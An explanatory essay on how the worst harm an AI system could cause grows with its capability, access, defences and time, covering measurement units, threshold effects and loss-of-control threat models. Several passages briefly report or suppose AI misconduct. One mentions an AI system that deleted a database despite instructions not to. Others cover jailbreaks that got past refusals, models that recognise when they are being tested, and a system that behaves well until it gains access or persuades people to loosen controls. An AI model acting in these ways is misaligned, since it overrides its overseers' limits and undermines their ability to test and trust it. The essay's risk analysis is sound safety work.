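# How the worst harm an AI system could cause grows with its capability

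## Background: capability, harm and the units used to measure them

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do serious damage and how people might prevent it. One open question is how the worst harm a system could cause grows with its capability. If a system becomes twice as capable, the worst harm might also double. It might barely change, because the damage depends on something the system still lacks, such as a laboratory or a bank account. Or it might rise a thousandfold, because the system can now complete the one step it used to fail. Capability here means what an AI system can do at its best, as shown by tests or ordinary use. The worst achievable harm is, roughly, the largest damage that a determined attempt with the system could cause. Capability has no agreed unit and harm has several, so claims that either has doubled need some care.

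### Models, agents and the ways they do harm

A model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by having a computer work through billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound and adjust the numbers until they yield good predictions. A system is the model plus whatever its developer builds around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, illustrates the difference with two products from the American company OpenAI. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters to it.

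An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. Its developers connect a model to tools (a browser, a memory, control of a computer) and to software that returns the result of each action to the model, so that the agent can plan, act, check the result and try again with little human help. A model without tools can harm someone only through a person who acts on its output, but with a server and a payment card it can act on its own. The possible damage therefore depends on both the model and its access, meaning the tools, accounts, money, machines and permissions that the system can use.

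Superintelligence usually means AI that would outperform the best humans at practically every intellectual task. No such system exists. Present models beat specialists at some tasks and do worse than them at others, so the roughly human-level agent that people often picture as a step towards superintelligence may never arrive as a distinct stage.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by who or what bears the main responsibility. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to do damage, and the system may work exactly as designed. In misalignment, the system pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. An accident involves neither an intent to do damage nor an unintended goal, as when an agent deletes the wrong records because it misread a file name. Classifications differ on where accidents belong. Bengio and colleagues group unreliable behaviour with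 loss of control under "malfunctions", while Grey and Segerie treat accidents as an amplifier that makes every other risk more likely and more severe.

The size of the worst case depends a lot on whether the harm is intended. Someone who misuses a system, or a misaligned system itself, can look for the most damaging option and try again after a failure. An accident ordinarily involves neither, so it tends to cause much less harm than the same system could have caused. Both classifications also include systemic harms, such as mass unemployment, which arise as many systems spread through society. These harms fit poorly with a question about what one system could do, however serious they are.

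### How researchers measure capability

The most common measure of capability is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers record the share a model gets right. Benchmarks are good for ranking models but don't reliably show how far apart they are. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) illustrates this with a school test. A pupil with 6 marks out of 10 is probably better at maths than a pupil with 4, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. A score of zero also seldom means complete inability, so a doubled score need not mean doubled ability. Similarly, degrees Celsius are equal steps, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C because the zero is a convention. "Twice as hot" has a meaning only on a scale with a true zero, such as kelvin.

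Lewis adds that the value of a given improvement depends on the task. An autopilot is useless until it gets the last fraction of a percent right, whereas a model that made scientific breakthroughs on a small share of its attempts would already change the world. Harmful tasks also differ in this way. An attacker who gets only one chance needs a high success rate, but a low one is enough if the attacker can retry easily without being noticed.

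A different approach measures the length of the tasks that an agent can complete. The best-known figures are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*; METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to carry out software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks, usually six times per task, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

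P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a human expert needs, α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is its "50% time horizon". GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is the time an expert would need, and agents usually finish several times faster. GPT-5's success rate also varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

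Hours have a true zero and can be doubled, but METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and makes them self-contained with clear criteria for success, unlike most paid work. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Claude Opus 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If hours measured capability itself, then, as Lewis observes, this single version update would be a bigger advance than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

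The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all known scores together. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI set an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It regards equal steps on the index as equally impressive, while granting that other quantities people care about may not follow the same line. Lewis disputes even the equal steps, since they come from the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, and other curves fit the data about as well. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling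 of METR's time horizon. A move from 145 to 150 is thus a gain of about 3% on one scale and 100% on the other, and neither figure is wrong.

Giving AI models and human experts the same problems allows their abilities to be compared without inventing a unit, and the results are easy to understand. Bengio and colleagues report that in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score. Once a model surpasses the best humans, however, the comparison can no longer measure how far ahead it is. The comparison also applies only to the skill tested. Bengio and colleagues call AI abilities "jagged" because a model that succeeds at a hard task may fail at an easier one, and they conclude that a single metric cannot capture these abilities.

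Tests can also overstate or understate what a model can do. Models often do better on benchmarks than in real work, partly because test questions have leaked into their training data. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. "Twice as capable" is therefore too vague to support many conclusions about the worst achievable harm. A statement such as "this agent completes that stage of a network intrusion in nine attempts out of ten" is much more informative.

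### Units of harm, and some disasters for scale

Harm is easier to measure than capability, provided the unit is specified. The usual units are deaths, money lost and people affected. Assessments also usually consider whether the affected society can recover, which is not expressed as a number.

Three disasters that did not involve AI give a sense of scale. In March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died, the deadliest accident in aviation history. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at 5.4 billion dollars. Flights stopped and hospitals postponed operations, but the harm is most naturally measured in money, and most of the machines were running again within days. COVID-19 caused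 between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths worldwide, so even for the most closely watched pandemic in history, the death toll is uncertain by a factor of about two.

The ratios between these death tolls are more informative than the totals. COVID-19 killed at least 25,000 times as many people as the Tenerife collision, the worst air crash. The human population, a little over 8 billion, is only about 230 to 550 times the COVID-19 toll. By ratio, the pandemic is therefore closer to human extinction than to the Tenerife collision. A thousandfold increase in achievable harm would raise the toll of such a crash to just under 600,000 deaths, but would raise that of a pandemic above the number of people alive.

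Grey and Segerie sort harms by severity. Local harms affect thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. Catastrophic harms affect about a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people today, across a wide area, but humanity could eventually recover from them. Existential harms are those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Grey and Segerie's historical examples of catastrophe include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, perhaps 3 to 6% of those then alive. The influenza therefore meets the one-tenth threshold only if the sick are counted along with the dead. A threshold in "people affected" and a threshold in deaths can differ by a factor of ten or more, and writers on AI risk do not always say which they mean.

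A harm that kills fewer people can also be harder to recover from. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as an existential harm, and such a regime might take power with fewer deaths than an ordinary war causes. Europe, by contrast, recovered from the Black Death despite its high death toll.

### AI in December 2026, and why the shape of the curve matters

Capability has risen fast on every measure just described. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has climbed by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models not trained to reason this way gained 6 points a year. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, wrote that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. In May 2026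 METR warned that its own measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. The two figures rest on different success rates, so the gap between them exaggerates the progress of those months. Still, the earlier review's list of things AI could not do, which included multi-day projects and mathematics that needs new ideas, cannot be relied on to describe AI at the end of 2026.

AI now also speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on a small team's 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges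 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The evidence that development has accelerated is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

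Developers have begun to discuss how to pace the growth of AI capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it useful for research but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, because it does not measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where developers teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Such a plan also works only if the worst harm a model could cause stays manageable between one limit and the next.

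The shape of the curve matters in practice because it affects whether people could learn from smaller AI disasters before a much larger one. Aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from one crash after another, and no single crash was big enough to stop that process. If achievable harm rises smoothly with capability, AI may follow a similar course, with small disasters before large ones. If it rises in jumps, years of minor trouble could precede a far larger disaster and teach people little about it. Grey and Segerie sketch both courses, a long period of potentially catastrophic risk and a sudden arrival of existential risk, in a diagram that they label as illustrative and not a forecast. Even early disasters would not guarantee a response. COVID-19 was a very clear warning, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to protect people from the next pandemic.

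People disagree sharply about how much harm the most capable AI systems could cause. Some expect a low ceiling, at or near the damage that well-equipped humans can already do. They think the need for physical means, the unpredictability of the world and diminishing returns to intelligence will keep the worst harm at that level, however capable the system.

Others expect no limit on the harm short of human extinction. They think a sufficiently capable system would find or build whatever it lacked, and that the obstacles facing present models would only delay it.

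## What "the worst harm a system could cause" means

People who expect a low ceiling on AI harm and people who expect none disagree about a maximum. They can also talk past each other, if one has in mind what a model could do through a chat window this afternoon and the other what it could do with a bank account and a year to work. An exact definition has to fix those conditions. Let c be the system's capability, a the access it starts with, d the defences it meets and t the time available. The worst achievable harm is then

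H(c, a, d, t) = the largest h for which P(harm ≥ h) ≥ p

The probability is the chance that a determined attempt under those conditions causes the harm, whether a person directs the system or the system acts on its own. Anyone using the definition has to choose and state the minimum probability p. The unit of harm also matters, because one system may have a higher H than another when harm is measured in deaths but a lower H when it is measured in dollars.

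### Why p matters

A program that types random characters has a tiny chance of typing the password to a power station's control system. If "could cause" covered every harm with a nonzero chance, that program and a superintelligence would have nearly the same worst case, and the curve of harm against capability would be nearly flat.

Machine learning researchers face a similar problem in deciding which questions a model can solve, since a lucky guess proves little. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's reach only if its chance of success on one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Small chances are also hard to rule out by testing. A model that fails 128 times out of 128 may still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (3/128), at 95% confidence (*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, 2026). By the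 same rule, an evaluator who chose p = 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 straight failures to show that the true rate is below p.

Older industries often draw the whole curve. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe diagrams with a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people on the vertical axis. H is one point on a similar curve whose vertical axis shows the chance that an attempt succeeds.

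As an invented example, suppose an attempt has a 90% chance of doing nothing, a 9% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1% chance of killing a million. H is then 1,000 deaths if p is 10%, and a million if p is 1%. Two people who agree on every fact about this system could still give worst cases that differ by a factor of 1,000, by choosing different values of p. There is no correct value of p, though a low one makes more sense when the harm is permanent.

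### Expected harm, past harm, inclination and uplift

Expected harm is an average over all outcomes. In the invented example it comes to 10,090 deaths per attempt, or about 100 a year if someone tries once a century. Koessler and colleagues define risk as likelihood and severity together, and criticise AI developers for setting their capability thresholds mostly by what could happen. Such thresholds may be too strict, because attackers may never get hold of the model or society may strengthen its defences. The same criticism would apply to treating H as a measure of risk, since risk also depends on how many people or systems will actually try.

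Past harm is usually well below H, because few people have made a determined attempt to cause harm. Occasionally it exceeds H by chance. A clean record is weak evidence that H is low. For example, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but nuclear arsenals could have caused enormous harm throughout that time.

A system may be able to do things that it almost never does. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* gives the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that usually refused requests for harmful content, but that users could "jailbreak" by finding wordings that got past the refusals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats capability and inclination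 as separate things to assess, with capability used to find the hazard and inclination used to judge how likely it is to cause harm. H deliberately leaves out inclination, so it is a poor guide to what a well-behaved assistant ordinarily does, but a better guide to what could happen if a criminal stole the model or its training had gone wrong.

H is also not very informative about blunders. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes between harm caused by a model succeeding at something people do not want and harm caused by it failing at something they do want. More capability could well reduce the harm from failures while raising H.

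Uplift is H minus the worst harm that the same people could do without the AI. An engineer who already knows how to wreck a chemical plant can still do so with an AI system's help, so H is high, but the system has added almost nothing. If the system enables a novice to do the same, nearly all of the harm is uplift. A system's uplift therefore depends on who is using it. When a misaligned system acts alone, there is no user to compare it with, so H is the more natural measure.

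### With safeguards and without

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter the models' outputs and watch for suspicious accounts. These safeguards are part of the defences d, so every system has one maximum harm with them and another without them.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes arguments about both. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A developer might argue that a system is capable of serious harm but that restrictions prevent it. That argument fails if someone removes the restrictions or steals the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Or the developer might argue that the system could not do serious harm however anyone modified or used it. The paper lists refusal training as support for this much stronger claim, but someone who has the weights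 can often train the refusals away, so refusals lower only the maximum with safeguards.

For a model whose weights anyone can download, the relevant maximum is the harm it could cause without safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this maximum for an OpenAI model before its release. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields and compared it with models already available. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the maximums with and without safeguards both matter, and the difference between them is roughly how much more harm someone could cause by stealing the weights.

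### Missiles, the internet and a million copies

A ten-line program could launch a country's nuclear missiles whenever a sensor reading passed a certain level. It would have almost no capability, but the worst harm it could cause (H) would be as large as the arsenal allows.

Computers have come close to this position. In November 1979 the American and Canadian air defence command reported a Soviet missile attack, and someone woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser. The apparent cause, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, was routine testing of an overworked computer system. After another false warning in 1980, bomber crews started their engines. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* quotes the Pentagon's explanation that a 46-cent chip "simply wore out". In a memo that TIME later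 described, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that the automated warnings would sometimes mislead. He also assured Carter that there was no chance of anyone taking an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information. Nobody had measured that risk, but Brown had identified why the computers were harmless. They could raise an alarm but could not launch anything. The Soviet Union later gave a machine a larger role. If sensors detect a nuclear strike, its Perimeter system, in service since 1985, can pass on a launch order that commanders entered in advance, even if those commanders are dead.

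The ten-line program has launch authority, so it is as dangerous as its high score indicates, and a definition that gave it a low score would be misleading. In one sense the harm can still be attributed to the missiles, since whoever connected the program could already have launched them, which makes the uplift about zero. The high score comes from a and is not evidence about c.

Kaj Sotala notes in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal. Sotala concludes that it is a mistake to worry only about superintelligence, since an AI system needs only the abilities that a particular catastrophe requires. How good those abilities must be depends on the defences. An ability to carry out biological attacks that would be a major threat to an unprepared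 world might be a minor threat to a well-protected one.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any possible access, its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the access it has now, and its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with access it can obtain from its current position. A model sitting unused in storage can hold a conversation only in the absolute sense. In their example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could find a calculator. Connecting a model to the internet leaves c unchanged but can raise H a great deal, partly because the internet leads to many other kinds of access.

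*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) instead counts the actions an agent can take with its tools as capabilities, so adding a browser makes the agent more capable. This is convenient for deciding which agents need the strictest controls, but it hides the trade-off between what a system can do and what people have connected it to.

An instruction is also a much weaker limit than a missing tool. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, mention an AI system that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. The worst case therefore includes any harm the system has the means to cause, even if its instructions forbid it, unless software enforces the prohibition.

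The computing power to run many copies of a system is access as well. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 1 in 1,000, a single copy falls far short of a p of 10%. If attempts are independent, a thousand copies have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and a million copies are practically certain to succeed, so a harm that was out of reach for one copy is well within reach for many. Real attempts are seldom independent. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, and on tasks like those that GPT-5 failed every time in METR's tests, a million copies may do no better than one. Defenders may also notice the early failures and fix the vulnerability before a later attempt succeeds. Extra copies help more dependably when a harm requires a lot of work done at once, such as a fraud that requires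 a million simultaneous conversations.

### Capability and access can partly replace each other

Sharkey and colleagues call capability and access "orthogonal", meaning that either can change while the other stays the same. Both can raise H, so a system with less of one can sometimes make up for it with more of the other. For example, a crude script with an administrator's password can wipe a company's records, and a far more capable system without the password might do the same by exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee.

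Capability and access can substitute for each other only up to a point. A highly capable model does no harm if nobody runs it, and a simple script cannot work out anything new however much access it has. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that identical models carry different risks when their access differs, but they reject a universal formula that multiplies capability, access, autonomy and other factors. How much each factor matters depends on the pathway to harm. For instance, people can do severe harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy.

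A curve of worst harm against capability is therefore ambiguous without an assumption about the system's access. One option is to hold access fixed, for example at a browser, a payment card and a rented server, so that the curve shows the effect of extra capability alone. The other is to fix only the starting access and let the system earn, buy or steal more, or persuade people to grant it, within the time t. The second curve can never be lower than the first, and the gap between them probably widens as capability grows. Much of the dispute over whether worst harm has a ceiling seems to be about which curve describes the real world.

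### Whether capable systems end up with more access

Stix and colleagues think AI systems will gain more access over time. Every restriction makes a system less useful, and the loss grows as the system improves, so companies and governments will face pressure to relax the limits, especially if their rivals do. A very advanced system might also persuade people to give it more access or get around the controls. They expect society to eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely this outcome is.

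Sotala adds other reasons why people might set an AI free, including crime, a belief that confining it is wrong, too much confidence in its safety, and the desperation of someone close to death. Formal limits on an AI's authority may not restrict it much either. If an AI adviser has never been wrong, a company's managers may not dare to overrule it, and then it effectively runs the company.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that people can choose how much access to give an AI system. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but are vastly more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but deny that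 AI's power has to rise with them. They would put most of the effort into preventing that increase in power by giving each system only the access its task requires, auditing it, and installing automatic cut-offs. They also expect organisations to extend trust gradually, so a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would fail long before anyone let it make important decisions. On their site, AI as Normal Technology, they stress that a long causal chain separates gains in capability from effects on society, and that the risks arise when people deploy AI.

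The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, but the history behind it supports both sides, because human intelligence produced the tools and knowledge that gave humans power. Power can differ from intelligence at any given moment and still follow from it over a long enough time, which is one reason the definition includes t. Extending trust gradually is a good way to catch clumsy systems, but it works less well against a system that behaves well until it has the access it needs, or a reliable system that a thief controls. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that AI will help solve. They also leave military AI, including the missile case, out of their analysis.

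Stix and colleagues agree with the other camp that AI systems should have the minimum necessary access, and they would reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits. But they doubt that restraint will last. Whether it does probably depends on how much less useful it makes the system. Keeping launch codes from an AI system barely reduces its everyday usefulness, and some nuclear weapons have electronic locks that block arming without the right code. An agent with no internet connection, no accounts and no way to run code, however, is hardly worth buying. When estimating the worst case, it is reasonable to assume that access to a nuclear arsenal won't change, but much less reasonable to assume that a capable system will stay offline.

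## Why harm may rise smoothly or in jumps

Suppose an AI system keeps the same browser, payment card and rented server while its developers steadily improve the model. The worst harm the system could cause, H, may still rise unevenly. Around some levels of capability, called thresholds, a small improvement may greatly increase H. A threshold can arise because a harm takes many steps that must all succeed, because it depends on beating an opponent, or because it spreads by itself once started.

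### Chains of necessary steps

Imagine a plan with n steps, every one of which must work, and a system that gets each step right with probability r. If the steps are independent and the system cannot repair its mistakes, then

P(success) = r^n

For example, a 50-step plan succeeds 0.5% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, about 60% of the time at 99%, and about 95% at 99.9%. The first improvement makes success more than a hundred times as likely, and the second only about one and a half times as likely. Most of the change therefore happens within a fairly narrow range of reliability.

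H jumps even more sharply, because a harm counts towards it only once its chance reaches the chosen minimum, p. If p is 10%, the 50-step plan adds nothing to H at 95% per-step reliability, because it works only about 8% of the time. At 96%, it works about 13% of the time and counts in full. Some of that abruptness comes from how H is defined, since the plan's expected harm would rise by only about 70% over the same interval.

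The formula also gives the longest plan that a system can complete at a chosen success rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(r)

A model has a one-half chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps if it is 90% reliable on each step, 69 steps if it is 99% reliable, and 693 if it is 99.9% reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% scores only slightly higher on a short test, but it can finish tasks ten times as long.

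### Contests

Many harms require beating someone, such as a security team, a fraud department or an army. Economists describe such struggles with a contest success function, which turns the strength of each side into a chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, starts from a version by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which a side with strength x beats a side with strength y with probability

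x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m sets how decisive an advantage is. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that other writers call it the "technology parameter". In these models, x and y are the resources each side commits, so using them to represent AI capability goes beyond their original use.

A side with a 1.5-to-1 advantage wins 69% of the time if m is 2 and 98% of the time if m is 10. If m is 10, a side with two-thirds of its opponent's strength wins 2% of the time, but if it grows to 2.25 times its original strength, it wins 98%. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches Lanchester's equations of combat, in which the larger force always wins. If m is below 1, extra strength brings diminishing returns from the start.

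A series of contests can be more lopsided than any one of them. Hirshleifer (2000) observes in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* that each success makes the next more likely, so one side will probably dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low.

Harm can also level off as capability grows, when causing it depends on winning a contest against a fixed opponent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chess. Chess programs may keep getting stronger for a very long time, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so further strength makes almost no difference against a human.

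### Self-propagation

A computer worm or an infectious disease keeps growing only if each unit produces more than one successor on average, and the same would be true of an AI system that rented servers to run copies of itself. A small rise in that average can therefore greatly increase the harm. For example, an outbreak might start with 1,000 units. If each produces 0.9 successors, about 120 remain in the twentieth generation, and the outbreak dies out after producing some 10,000 units in all. If each produces 1.1, about a fifth more, there are about 6,700 in the twentieth generation and nearly 14 million in the hundredth, provided that they don't run out of hosts or machines first.

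*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) gives the physical example of a nuclear pile that goes quickly from essentially inert to extremely reactive. Grace explains that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are usually about this transition, not the sudden rise in explosive power, although people tend to confuse the two.

Harm can also spread without anything copying itself. Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures interact within a complex, tightly connected system until it breaks down. A minor disruption to a highly optimised supply chain could spread this way. The size of the harm depends more on the system attacked than on the attacker, so a modest gain in capability might have very large effects.

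### How separate pathways combine

A system usually has several pathways to serious harm, and someone making a determined attempt can choose the worst one that has a good enough chance. If pathway i would cause harm h_i and succeeds with probability P_i(c) at capability c, then

H(c) = the largest h_i for which P_i(c) ≥ p

On a graph, H follows whichever pathway is highest at each level of capability (the upper envelope of the pathways). This table shows an invented example.

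| Capability (arbitrary units) | Pathway that comes within reach | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Train derailment | 100 |
| 35 | Chemical release | 5,000 |
| 50 | Long regional blackout | 50,000 |
| 65 | Engineered pandemic | 50 million |

H rises fiftyfold at the second pathway, tenfold at the third and a thousandfold at the fourth. The last jump is so large because no pathway does more harm than a blackout but less than a pandemic. If another pathway could kill a million people and came within reach at a capability of 60, it would split that jump into a twentyfold jump followed by a fiftyfold one.

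The worst harms are also not necessarily the hardest to cause. If the pandemic came within reach at 30, the chemical release and the blackout would never appear on the envelope, and H would go straight from 100 deaths to 50 million.

Explosives had a gap of this kind. According to Grace, nobody by 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT for its weight, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump to nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones. There was no intermediate kind of explosive to invent first. For AI, the most likely gap is probably between pathways that take some effort for each victim and pathways that spread by themselves.

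### What smooths the curve

If there are many pathways to harm, with different severities and levels of difficulty, the worst harm an AI system could cause rises in small steps as its capability grows. Partial success smooths the rise further, because the harm from a single pathway can then grow gradually. For example, an AI system that could disable only three of ten targeted power stations today might disable five next year. Partial success has less of a smoothing effect on self-propagating harms, since a virus that falls just short of sustaining its spread still dies out.

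Defenders use AI as well. In the contest formula only the ratio of x to y matters, so if attackers and defenders both double their strength, the result stays the same. Fogelson and colleagues caution that attack and defence may require different skills. One model might be better at finding software flaws and another at writing repairs. Many organisations are also slow to install repairs, and they remain unprotected until they do.

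Slow adoption is another reason to expect gradual change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the speed at which capabilities improve from diffusion, the speed at which existing capabilities transform the economy. It also cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

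However, diffusion smooths the total harm from AI much more than it smooths the worst case, because one determined user with early access may be enough to cause it. Adoption can also raise the risk while H stays flat. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that, for some dangerous abilities, crossing a fixed threshold brings most of the harm within reach and further improvement matters little. Cheaper models may later cross the same threshold, and then many more people could try to cause that harm.

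### The choice of axis and unit

Whether a rise looks like a jump also depends on how the graph measures capability. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% looks like a small gain on a test marked out of 100, but it requires a tenfold cut in the error rate. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, by one standard estimate of how models improve with scale, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computing power for training. A tenfold cut would then take about 3 million times as much. The success rate of the 50-step plan therefore jumps when plotted against the test score, but climbs over more than six tenfold increases when plotted against computing power. In practice, developers have found ways to cut errors that take much less computing power, such as training models to reason before they answer.

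Progress that is smooth for each unit of research effort may still be abrupt in calendar time. If AI speeds up AI research, that progress could happen in a few months, which would look like a jump to a government or a hospital.

Whether progress looks smooth or sudden depends just as much on what the vertical axis measures. AI Impacts estimates that the first nuclear weapons amounted to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive power per kilogram, but they may not have improved explosive power per dollar at all. In 2014 money, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton, while an early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with development costs included. The cost data are limited, and the TNT figure excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares costs per death instead. On that measure, the atomic bombs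 of the Second World War were roughly competitive with firebombing, and nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950.

Some measures of harm have a maximum. A death toll that starts at one can grow tenfold only about ten times before everyone is dead, so a curve of deaths must flatten at the top. It might flatten earlier. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that explaining how an unprecedented disaster could happen doesn't explain how extinction could, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt. Going from 99% of people dead to 100% adds only about 1% to the death toll, but it may be the largest jump in harm on the curve for someone who also counts the generations who would never be born.

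Fogelson and colleagues also warn against measuring only how often models misbehave. Suppose the rate of harmful behaviour halves every year while the harm from each incident triples. The model would look safer on tests that measure only frequency, yet expected harm would grow by half each year. They describe expected harm of this kind as growing without limit, which could be true for a long time if harm is measured in money, but not if it is measured in deaths.

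### The case for continuity

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes one school of thought that sees AI as a continuation of steam power, electricity and computing, with progress limited by data, algorithms and computing power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed argument for continuity. It argues that general capability rises smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. It doesn't claim that capability will rise smoothly over calendar time, and it accepts that AI-assisted research could speed progress up dramatically.

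One argument for smooth growth is that sudden leaps are rare in any technology that many people are working hard to improve. Researchers divide the work into smaller problems, and after they solve one, the others still limit overall progress. Katja Grace and colleagues searched the history of technology for exceptions and concluded that such leaps have a fairly low base rate, but they found several that amounted to more than a century of earlier progress. The low base rate is a reason not to expect a leap in next year's model, but it is much less reassuring about the worst case, because a single leap may be enough to cause it.

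The next premise is that general AI capability has so far risen smoothly with scale. In work by Owen that the paper cites, researchers could predict scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is accurate enough to plan a product, but not to predict whether an AI can complete a long chain of steps. A 50-step plan will almost certainly fail if each step is 79% reliable but will probably work if each step is 99% reliable, and those figures are only 20 points apart.

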